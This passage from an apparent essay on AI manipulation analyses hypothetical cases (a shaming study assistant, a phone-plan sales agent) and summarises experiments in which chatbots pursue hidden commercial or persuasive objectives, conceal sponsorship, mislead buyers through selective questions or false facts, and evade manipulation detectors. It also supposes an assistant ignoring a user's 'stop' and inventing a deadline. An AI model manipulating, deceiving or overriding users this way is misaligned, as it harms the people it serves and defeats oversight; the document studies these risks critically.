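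In the thesis case, the push counters weakness of will. Without it, the student would have stayed in bed against her better judgement, and the shame got her to act on that judgement. On Noggle's account, this pressure is not manipulative. But suppose she had been up until four with a sick child and rightly thought that she needed to sleep. If she then got up only to escape the assistant's disapproval, the same message would have made her act against her better judgement, so it would be manipulative. The push could also be manipulative on this account if the shame was excessive, because excessive shame is itself a mistake, even when the assistant uses it to prevent another one.

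Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia, partly because giving in to pressure can be sensible. The father may decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. He then does what he thinks best, but most people would still say that his daughter manipulated him.

### Keeping someone to a resolution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious case of helping someone resist temptation. Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, since the decision to leave was hers, and he plausibly does nothing wrong on balance. Yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation, which suggests that his tactic was still wrong to some degree.

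This is awkward for anyone who thinks that manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. They could deny that Irving did anything wrong. Or they could say that he briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy but increased it overall, so his act was wrong to some degree but justified. The second answer will not satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it overall.

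Tonya had not asked Irving to do this. Suppose she had told him beforehand to remind her of her worst night with her partner if she ever started packing to go back, even if it made her cry. Then much of the remaining wrong seems to disappear, because she chose the method as well as the goal. Renzo's objection that a well-meaning manipulator doesn't let the other person decide how to pursue her goal is also much weaker. There may still be a reason to try something gentler first. The student's assistant could begin by reminding her why she chose her topic, unless she has told it that such reminders never get her out of bed.

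### Five questions about a requested push

Someone judging a requested push can add these questions to the three tests:

1. Who authorised it? Permission has to come from the person being pushed, and she must have given it freely. The student's supervisor cannot give it for her.
2. Which tactics and which goal did she authorise, and is the goal one that permission can cover? Permission to shame her about her chapter does not cover remarks about her divorce. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish settings that a user chooses for a robot from changes that the robot makes on its own initiative. If the assistant discovers that mentioning her late father works best and starts to do so, it has made a change that she did not authorise.
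3. Does she know how it works and what it is for? She need not foresee each message, but she should know what kind of message to expect and who gains from it.
4. Can she stop it at once? This should take one word and no argument.
5. Does it rely on falsehood? A person can agree to be fooled, as a runner might who asks a friend to understate the distance left, but she has to have said so.

These questions overlap with the usual conditions for acceptable nudges in public policy. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener lists transparency, rationality and easy resistibility in an abstract reproduced by Greenwood (2022) in *Virtual Seminar*. The first two questions matter more here because the student designed the influence herself, while people rarely design the government nudges that affect them.

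The table applies the questions to the original push and to four variants of it.

| Variant | Authorised by her? | Tactic and goal covered? | Does she know how it works? | Can she stop it at once? | Free of falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original push | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant carries on after "stop" | No longer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant invents a deadline | Yes | Not the tactic | No | Yes | No |
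| The goal is extreme weight loss | In doubt | Not the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The app earns money by the minute | Yes | In part | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first variant, the student types "stop" at 6 a.m. and the assistant sends one more taunt. The assistant may be right that she would thank it later, but she had chosen that word to end the push, so the assistant no longer has her permission.

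In the second, the assistant invents a deadline, telling her that her supervisor wants the chapter by Friday. She writes twice as much as usual. This might also pass an outcome test, unless she cancels a dentist's appointment to meet the deadline. The lie also damages her control over the push. She can still type "stop", but she decides whether to do so based on a deadline that does not exist. If deadlines help her, she can set one herself on Sunday and tell the assistant to hold her to it.

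In the third variant, a user asks the assistant to shame her into extreme weight loss. Danger alone does not make her permission invalid. The patient in the surgery example may accept a risk of death, but the operation might cure her, and extreme weight loss offers no comparable benefit. If the user has an eating disorder, it may have shaped her request, so her calmer wishes on Sunday are no safer a guide than her wishes at six in the morning. Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be wrong to respect some of people's wishes about how they should change. The likely harm is reason enough for the assistant to refuse to support the weight loss or shame her, and to encourage her to get medical help.

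In the fourth variant, the operator of a coaching app earns more the longer the user spends on it. She agreed to be pushed towards writing, but any extra time she spends being encouraged is time away from writing. Unless the operator tells her how it makes money, she is wrong about what some of the messages are for. A judge with access to the logs could check whether the messages stop once she opens her chapter. Telling her about the payments would correct her mistake, but the operator would still gain from distracting her.

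### Sunday evening and six in the morning

On Sunday the student wants the assistant to push her on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she may want it to leave her alone. Definitions that refer to a person's will can be unclear about which wish counts. Robert Goodin, for example, defines manipulation as influence that is deceptive and goes against the target's "putative will", which Noggle explains as the decision she would have made without the influence. In that sense the push goes against the student's will, because she would have stayed in bed, but it agrees with the will she expressed on Sunday. Goodin would not call the original push manipulation in either case, because it does not deceive her.

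The case for following the student's earlier wish is that she was rested, could think about the whole week and expected to be tempted. At six in the morning, she may sincerely persuade herself that she writes badly when tired and will do twice as much tomorrow. If she then stays in bed, she is doing what she now thinks best, so she isn't akratic, and a push that gets her up against that judgement may count as manipulative on Noggle's account. But the philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will, which he takes to be giving up a resolution too readily. By his standard she is weak-willed, and the push helps her keep her resolution, which is why she asked for it.

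On the other hand, she knows things on Tuesday that she could not have known on Sunday, such as whether she has a fever. She is also the one who feels the shame. Suppose she types "stop" on ten mornings, eight when she is merely sleepy and two when she is ill. If the assistant always obeys, she loses eight mornings of writing, but if it never obeys, it shames her out of bed twice when she is ill. It cannot tell from one word whether she is sleepy or ill. She can make up the lost writing later, so obeying seems the better rule.

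She might try to give up this right in advance by telling the assistant to ignore her. Ulysses did this when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him until they had passed the Sirens. But he was facing death, and he knew the song would take away his judgement. An unfinished chapter hardly justifies such a strong commitment, and a weaker one would give her most of the benefit. "Stop" could end the day's messages immediately, while a request to cancel the whole arrangement would wait until the assistant had asked her again that evening. She could then skip a morning when she was sleepy without abandoning the plan, and she would get no further push before she had a chance to confirm.

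### What trials of AI coaching have found

The case for shame is weaker if people make as much progress without it. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three groups and asked each of them to set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, an AI coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and the third only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Leon's advantage over no support was about a third of a standard deviation, but its advantage over the questionnaire was too small to distinguish from chance.

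Leon asked people about their work and priorities and helped them word their goals, and nothing in its design required shaming them. Its users still felt more accountable for their goals than people in either of the other groups, and people who felt more accountable tended to report more progress. Leon did not change how far people pursued their goals for their own reasons rather than from guilt or outside pressure. This is mildly reassuring about process harm, though the measure combines several motives in one score, so a small rise in guilt might not show up.

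Leon also influenced which goals people chose. About 40% of the goals in its group were unrelated to careers, compared with 13% in the group without support and 11% in the questionnaire group. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that the conversations uncovered things people cared about more. That may be right, but Leon's influence complicates authorisation, because a coach that helps someone choose a goal also helps shape the permission it later relies on.

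The trial provides only weak evidence about harm. Schimpf and colleagues measured enthusiasm, commitment and satisfaction, but not distress. They analysed only 323 of the 517 people, mostly because of dropout, and anyone who found the experience unpleasant may have been among those who left.

Other researchers have built chatbots for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The method is close to Klenk's standard for non-manipulative influence, since its purpose is to reveal reasons. Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025), in *New Doc on the Block*, reviewed 15 studies of AI systems that use the method, mainly for smoking and other substance use. Users often found the systems supportive and non-judgemental. But only three of the studies were randomised trials, and only three reported substantial changes in behaviour. Thirteen described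 no specific measures to prevent false or inappropriate replies.

Two of the randomised trials are the closest to the thesis case because they compared a motivational chatbot with a confrontational one. The larger, *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024), involved 287 daily smokers. According to Karve and colleagues, these trials measured motivation or intention to quit, not whether people stopped smoking. The trials also assigned the chatbots at random, so they cannot show how people respond to confrontation they have asked for.

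A harsh tone may also provoke reactance, the urge to resist being told what to do. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) treats this as something designers must weigh against engagement when they choose how a chatbot gives feedback. In *Bloom* (2025), a study of Beebo, a chatbot that coaches people to be more active, one participant praised it for being "persistent but not aggressive". Participants did not see Beebo as their main source of accountability, but they valued its help in changing their plans when something got in the way (one mentioned rain). A suggestion for exercising indoors might have served the man with the fitness coach equally well that Thursday.

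## A sales agent whose persuasion happens to benefit the buyer

A sales agent's customer hasn't asked to be pushed, unlike the doctoral student, who chose her own goal and told the assistant how to push her. The agent's operator also profits when the customer buys. In the original case, an online shop's agent sold a woman a washing machine that suited her better than the one she would have chosen alone. The problem is easier to see with a subscription, because the same plan can suit one buyer and not another.

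Suppose a phone company trains an AI agent on completed sales of its premium plan, which costs $120 a year more than the basic one and includes calls and data abroad. A translator asks about the basic plan. The agent tells her, truthfully, that the premium plan is the company's most popular and that roaming charges surprise many people. It adds that she sounds like someone who hates nasty surprises, but it never asks whether she travels. She takes the premium plan, and two months later a new client starts sending her to Lisbon. Over the year the plan saves her $160 in roaming charges, leaving her $40 better off.

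The agent's persuasion is manipulation under the incentive test, since the agent learned these lines because they sell. It is not manipulation under the effect test if the baseline is no contact with the agent. The result of the intent test depends on which intent is meant.

### The intent to sell and the intent to mislead

The agent clearly meant to sell the plan, since it would have had no reason to bring up roaming charges if the sale had been certain whatever it said. But the intent to sell isn't enough to make this manipulation. If it were, all selling would be manipulation, including a shop assistant recommending an umbrella on a wet day.

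An intent to mislead is much narrower. An agent that aimed to mislead would choose a pitch that exaggerates roaming costs over an accurate one, even if it expected both to sell equally well. The phone company's agent would use either, because its training rewarded only sales. It will mislead buyers whenever that sells better, but misleading them is not its aim.

The intent criterion falls between the effect and incentive criteria. An agent that is indifferent between an accurate pitch and an exaggerated one lacks due regard for the buyer's reasoning, so it meets the intent criterion even when it happens to use the accurate pitch. The agent may meet the criterion through this indifference even if it never tried to fool the translator.

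### A thousand buyers

The translator's $40 is weak evidence about the agent, which would have used the same lines on someone who never leaves the country. Suppose it sells the plan to 1,000 people in this way. For 700 of them, the plan saves $160 in roaming charges, so they gain $40 each. The other 300 hardly travel and save only $30, so they lose $90 each. Together the buyers gain

700 × $40 − 300 × $90 = $28,000 − $27,000 = $1,000

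or $1 each on average. An effect test that compares the average buyer with no contact therefore passes the agent.

A neutral adviser would have recommended the plan only to the 700, for a total gain of $28,000, or $28 for each of the 1,000 people. Compared with that, the agent costs them $27 each on average. The whole loss falls on the 300 who hardly travel, since the others would have bought the plan either way.

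The agent also passed only narrowly. If eight of the 700 had stayed at home that year and lost $90 instead, the average would have been a loss of four cents, and the agent would have failed the test even though it used the same lines.

No real adviser is perfect, so suppose she misjudges a share *e* of the people in each group. The average gain is then 28 − 55*e* dollars, which is $22.50 if she gets one person in ten wrong. It falls to the agent's $1 only when *e* reaches about 0.49, so an adviser barely more accurate than a coin toss would match the agent. The agent produces its small surplus only because 70% of its customers travel.

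### The message, the buyer and the system

Someone who reads only the messages sees the same text 1,000 times, with two true statements and some mild flattery. Someone who follows up with individual buyers finds that the translator gained and that a baker who spent the year at home lost. Someone who studies the system compares its recommendations for people with different needs.

| What one judges | The translator | The baker |
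|---|---|---|
| The message | True statements and mild flattery | True statements and mild flattery |
| The buyer's outcome | $40 better off | $90 worse off |
| The system | Recommends the plan whatever the buyer needs | Recommends the plan whatever the buyer needs |

The two sales differ only in their outcomes, and nothing the agent did explains the difference. The outcomes still matter for purposes such as compensation, since the baker may deserve her money back and the translator has no loss to claim for. But anyone deciding whether the company should keep using the agent has to judge the system, so the translator's sale counts against it as much as the baker's.

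It is harder to say whether the agent manipulated the translator. On Klenk's account it manipulated both women, because it would have used the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons to them. Barnhill's definition covers influence that is typically against a person's interests, and it is less clear whether the pitch fits. Most people who hear it gain from it, but buying things because of flattery and a vague fear of surprises is arguably against people's interests in most cases, even if buying this plan is not. The answer depends on how broadly one describes the influence.

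### Changing the buyer's needs

An investigator can test whether a benefit was a coincidence by replaying the conversation and changing only the buyer's needs. Suppose the translator now mentions that she has not been abroad for ten years. If the agent still recommends the premium plan, her gain in the original conversation was not a result of the agent's judgement.

Repeating this over many conversations gives a score, which is the percentage of suited buyers to whom the agent recommends the plan minus the percentage of unsuited buyers to whom it does. The phone company's agent recommends the plan to everyone, so it scores 100 − 100 = 0. A perfect adviser scores 100, and one who misjudges a tenth of each group scores 90 − 10 = 80.

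The test should track the agent's recommendation, because a change in wording can be misleading. When the translator says she never travels, a capable agent may keep recommending the same plan but praise its peace of mind instead of its roaming, adapting to what will persuade her rather than to what she needs. A second check keeps her needs fixed and changes what the company earns from each plan. If the agent starts recommending the basic plan once it earns the company more, its recommendation depends on the company's earnings.

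An agent can steer a buyer through its choice of question, so asking about needs is not enough to pass. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is far more comfortable, pair A is far better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. One simulated buyer cares most about comfort and another cares most about A's strong feature, but both rank comfort above battery life. Both truthfully answer "comfort" and get a recommendation for B, in identical transcripts. On Li's scale of how well a product suits a buyer, B scores 0.80 to A's 0.53 for the first buyer, but 0.53 to A's 0.76 for the second.

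Li then told a language model to ask this kind of one-sided question in 40 simulated cases. A separate recommender, which did not know which product was sponsored, chose the sponsored one in 70% of cases, compared with 40% after neutral questions. Buyers lost nothing in the 16 cases where the sponsored product was the best choice, so all of the loss came from the other 24. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform benefited from one product, changed no choices. The buyers were invented and the products in each pair were nearly identical, so these figures cannot show how often real shops steer people like this. The headphones example still shows that a transcript alone may not reveal whether a purchase suits the buyer.

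### Experiments with shopping assistants

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so any match between a sponsored book and a reader's taste was luck. When a search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, roughly what random choice would give. The share was 61.2% when a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, and fewer than a quarter of the people who used that chatbot noticed any bias.

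Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. The chatbots would pass an outcome test based on this measure.

The measure is weak, however. All the books came from two crowd-sourced lists of the best of their decade, so few readers could have ended up with a really bad one. A chatbot that has just praised a book may also raise the reader's opinion of it without making the book any better. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, but hardly changed in the search group.

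The chatbots rarely lied, and they made up facts about sponsored books only about three percentage points more often than about other books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached warnings to its rivals or described them flatly, though this is a correlation. A search for false statements would have missed nearly all of the chatbots' attempts to steer buyers.

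*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models that recommended flights for a booking company, which earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested but did not require favouring those airlines. Their flights cost much more than otherwise similar ones, so the better option was always clear. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

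On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of poorer ones. By the counterfactual check, they were responding to the user, but to her wealth rather than her needs, since a richer passenger can afford the higher fare more easily but gets nothing extra for it.

These models followed a suggestion in their instructions, whereas the phone company's agent learned from its sales. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to studying that kind of learning. El and Zou had two small models write pitches for electronic goods, let simulated customers pick the better of two pitches, and trained the models on the winners. Both models were told to stay truthful, but they began to misdescribe products more often. The rate rose from 0.91% of pitches to as much as 1.43% for one model, and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for the other.

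The first of these, a relative rise of 57%, amounts to only about one extra misleading pitch in 200. Real people also preferred one trained model's pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of comparisons. El and Zou counted misdescriptions but not sales to people the product didn't suit. An agent can make many such sales while sticking to the facts, as the phone company's does.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

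The phone company's agent works openly for the company, but an assistant that seems to be on the user's side can also have a commercial objective. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decisions with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden objective, or an agent with a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics.

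In the personal scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the agent given only the hidden objective, 41.5% with the agent also given the tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent. The paper reports both 28.3% and 35.8% for the neutral agent, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way. Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful, including 87% of those who discussed money with the agent given only the hidden objective.

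The hidden objective in this study always pointed to a harmful option, so the results cannot show what happens when a hidden objective suits the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* varied this in its PUPPET experiment, in which 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. For some participants, the model secretly pursued a harmful objective, such as convincing them that paid mental health tools work better than free ones. For others, it pursued a beneficial objective just as secretly and with the same tactics available. A third group talked to a neutral version.

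A harmful objective roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief. A person the model secretly steered towards a good belief was in much the same position as the translator, because the researchers had chosen the objective for her and the same method could just as easily have been used for the opposite one.

The researchers also ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on the conversations. Only an overall persuasiveness rating correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). This fits the case of the 1,000 buyers, where identical messages had different results. The tools can still be useful, since they are meant to identify tactics rather than predict effects. The researchers measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so some of the shifts may have faded within days.

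### Honest salespeople earn commission too

A defender of the phone company could fairly point out that honest salespeople also earn commission, so commission alone doesn't prove manipulation. The test is whether the commission changes the recommendation. An honest seller asks whether the buyer travels and sells the baker the basic plan.

Honesty costs her $6,000, though. At $20 a sale, she earns $14,000 from the 700 people the plan suits, while the agent brings in $20,000. A person may give up that money out of conscience, or because she wants her customers to come back. Training on sales alone gives the agent no incentive to give it up, because the reward leaves out the $27,000 that the other 300 buyers lose.

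The company could change the agent's reward, much as some countries have banned commission for human financial advisers. It could deduct a penalty for every complaint from an unsuited buyer. If one in four unsuited buyers complained, the penalty would have to exceed $80 to make selling to them a net loss for the agent.

Customers also know that a salesperson is there to sell, and can discount what she tells them. It may be much less obvious that an AI assistant is selling something. Wu and colleagues note that users commonly assume an assistant's answers are roughly objective, and in their tests GPT-5.1 failed to disclose a sponsorship 89% of the time. An agent that buyers mistake for an impartial adviser misleads them about itself, even if everything it tells them about the product is true.

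*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the advertisements that ChatGPT now carries on its free and low-cost tiers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. The click should make it fairly clear that a business is behind the agent, but it gives the agent no reason to ask what the user needs.

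Disclosure makes an influence less covert and gives the buyer a reason to check the advice, but it doesn't change the agent's reward or aim. How much it helps seems to depend on what it reveals. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, and the difference could have been due to chance.

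A more detailed disclosure worked much better in Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM marked manipulative replies from the third reply onwards. People could open a marked reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and which objective it served. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the agent's objective on a 100-point scale with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it. DISARM may have worked better because it shows how the agent is promoting its objective, whereas a "Sponsored" label identifies the product. The comparison is rough, though, because the label experiment measured choices and this one measured beliefs.

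DISARM also took its information from the agent's own plan, which no ordinary shop would share. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels agreed with their own barely more often than chance. They also cite earlier research in which disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes led people to give the biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

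The experiment did not include an honest agent, so it cannot show whether such warnings also put people off good advice. Suppose a warning makes four fifths of the phone company's 1,000 buyers refuse the plan, whatever their needs. The average gain falls from $1 to 20 cents, because the warning keeps 240 people from a bad purchase but also keeps 560 from a good one. If the warning instead prompts people to look up what they spent on roaming last year, perhaps four fifths of the unsuited buyers will refuse but only a tenth of the suited ones, which would raise the average gain to $19.80.

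## What experiments show about tactics, aims and effects

Each of the four cases was designed to make the criteria disagree, so they are not evidence of how often the criteria disagree in practice. If systems that use guilt and fear nearly always changed people's minds, and other systems rarely did, an investigator could count manipulative tactics instead of measuring effects, which is harder. Several research teams have run relevant experiments, and one team recorded both tactics and effects in the same conversations.

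### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They ran a separate experiment for each subject in each country, with 10,101 participants in total.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the opinion was about a currently debated question, such as whether police should use facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't.

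The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. In the tactics group, people talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy, and was told to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. In the goal group, Gemini also had a hidden goal, but it was not told to use those tactics and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The card group read cards with short arguments that favoured one side, instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

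A language model then read Gemini's replies in the policy conversations and looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false urgency and unfairly blaming another group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the tactics group and 8.8% in the goal group.

The table shows how many people changed their beliefs in the direction Gemini or the cards favoured. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or leaning that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

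| Belief change | Tactics group | Goal group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy, changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health, changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In policy, the tactics group saw more than three times as many cues as the goal group, but nearly the same share of people changed their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues measured two belief outcomes and two behaviour outcomes for each of three topics. The two AI groups differed reliably on only three of the twelve outcomes, one in finance and two in health, and on none in policy, the only topic for which anyone counted the cues.

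The tactics may still have had an effect. The gap between 49% and 46% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, because each figure comes from about 500 people. If each conversation had five replies, the minimum, and cues fell on them independently, about 84% of conversations in the tactics group and 37% in the goal group would have contained a cue. If cues alone explained the gap, encountering one would raise a person's chance of changing sides by 7 or 8 percentage points. An effect of that size would matter a good deal in a close vote, but the experiment was too small to detect it reliably.

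On health topics, Gemini given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants did find it repetitive. The cards may also have been unusually convincing, because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. If so, Gemini did poorly partly because it was compared with a strong baseline.

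With manipulative instructions, Gemini did about as well as the health cards at strengthening beliefs, and better at getting people to change sides. This is the study's best evidence that such instructions can increase an effect. But the researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible.

People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act as Gemini encouraged. Belief change was more common where Gemini maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions that the participant relied on. Appeals to guilt may put people off, but Gemini may also have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to separate these explanations. The correlations are also fragile, because Akbulut and colleagues did not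 correct them for the number of comparisons and had to revise them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

### How the three groups fit the criteria

In the tactics group, Gemini's use of the tactics it was given does not establish intent. A model can follow an order to use guilt, much as it follows an order to write in French, without predicting that guilt will work on a particular person. The cues in the goal group are arguably better evidence of intent, even though there were fewer of them, because Gemini chose those means itself. To establish a represented aim, the researchers would have had to change what works on a participant and see whether Gemini changed its approach. In the card group, the aims were those of the people who picked one-sided arguments for the cards.

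The measure also matches the effect criterion only loosely. The researchers counted how many people shifted, whatever the reason, so someone who changed sides because of a good argument counts the same as someone who did so out of fear. The measure also doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and an investor whom Gemini talked out of the risky fund may have been better off. The baseline was itself one-sided reading, so the comparison shows how much more people shift after a conversation than after that reading.

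Results also vary with the kind of effect and with the audience. About 15% of people in each AI group gave up some of their bonus for a political cause, compared with 12% of card readers, a gap that could be due to chance. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US on 22 of 24 comparisons, so an effect test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

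The cue counts come closest to measuring process harm, but they depend on the accuracy of the model that did the counting. The model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

The researchers did not test the incentive criterion. They did not vary what Gemini's training rewarded, and nobody earned anything when a participant changed their mind.

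### Covert argument over eight weeks

In the DeepMind experiments, the researchers set the topic of conversation. In everyday use, a chatbot that hides its purpose has to wait until a relevant topic comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such a chatbot can change people's views. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

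Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot was instructed to change people's minds without their knowledge, so it looks manipulative by the intent criterion, with the usual caveat about instructions, but it had almost no effect. The open conversation had a large effect, although people could see what the chatbot was trying to do and could argue back. Someone who ranked the two by how far they moved opinion would call the wrong one manipulative.

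The eight-week result doesn't show that hiding a purpose makes an argument weaker, because economic policy may have come up only a few times, and the covert group may have heard much less argument than the open group heard in one sitting. In the studies of advisers with hidden objectives, people asked about the decision that the agent wanted to influence, and a single conversation swayed many of them. The eight-week result is better evidence of what a covert political chatbot can do in ordinary use.

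It may also help explain a puzzle that *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) raised a week earlier. Chatbots do very well in persuasion studies, often moving opposition voters by 10 points or more in the experiments described in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). But Tadepalli found no evidence of comparable effects in the real world. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

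If an operator pushed 100 million users toward the same answer, even a one-percentage-point increase in each user's chance of giving it would lead about a million more of them to do so.

Experiments on disclosure give mixed evidence on how much covertness matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues on which AI had proved persuasive. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and showed its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion by at least two points on every issue, while a label alone had little effect.

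By contrast, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, detected no loss of persuasive effect when they warned people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale with the warning and 10.9 without it. The two findings may be compatible, because this experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, and participants did not see the instructions. People may also discount a one-sided case about a policy once they know its purpose, but find it harder to discount a fact that contradicts a conspiracy theory.

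### Facts, and false ones

Research on AI persuasion suggests why guilt and fear might add so little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual content in the replies affected persuasion more than model size or tailoring to the individual. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single written message, and 36% to 42% of their effect remained a month later.

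A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 5 points more, mainly because they could supply more information faster.

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's conspiracy experiments, GPT-4 lost most of its effect when it had to persuade people without facts, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling GPT-4 only to inform people, rather than to persuade them, made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. Nobody could tell from the change in belief alone which of these two instructions GPT-4 had been given.

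Instructions do matter in some settings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models clearly persuaded people when told to argue for a side. Without that instruction, a model's own political leaning had no detectable influence. The apparent conflict with the conspiracy result may come from what the replies contained. GPT-4 still gave people counterarguments when told only to inform, while a model that answers a political question without taking a side may give little that points in one direction. On this reading, the content of the replies explains most of the effect, and an instruction to persuade matters to the extent that it makes the content one-sided.

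Persuasion through facts can still be manipulative, since the claimed facts may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model that persuades people with a dozen plausible statistics, three of them false, leaves them with false beliefs, the clearest kind of faulty mental state. It might do this without appealing to guilt or fear. None of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted covers an ordinary false statement about a policy, so a cue count could miss such a case.

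People do not reliably notice when an AI misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Several leading models, which were allowed to lie, could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and came away trusting AI more. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

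However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief than promoting it did, and a later correction could undo the effect of promoting it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote it.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an effect measured on one model will hold for another, even if both have the same instructions.

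### Which criterion can stand in for another

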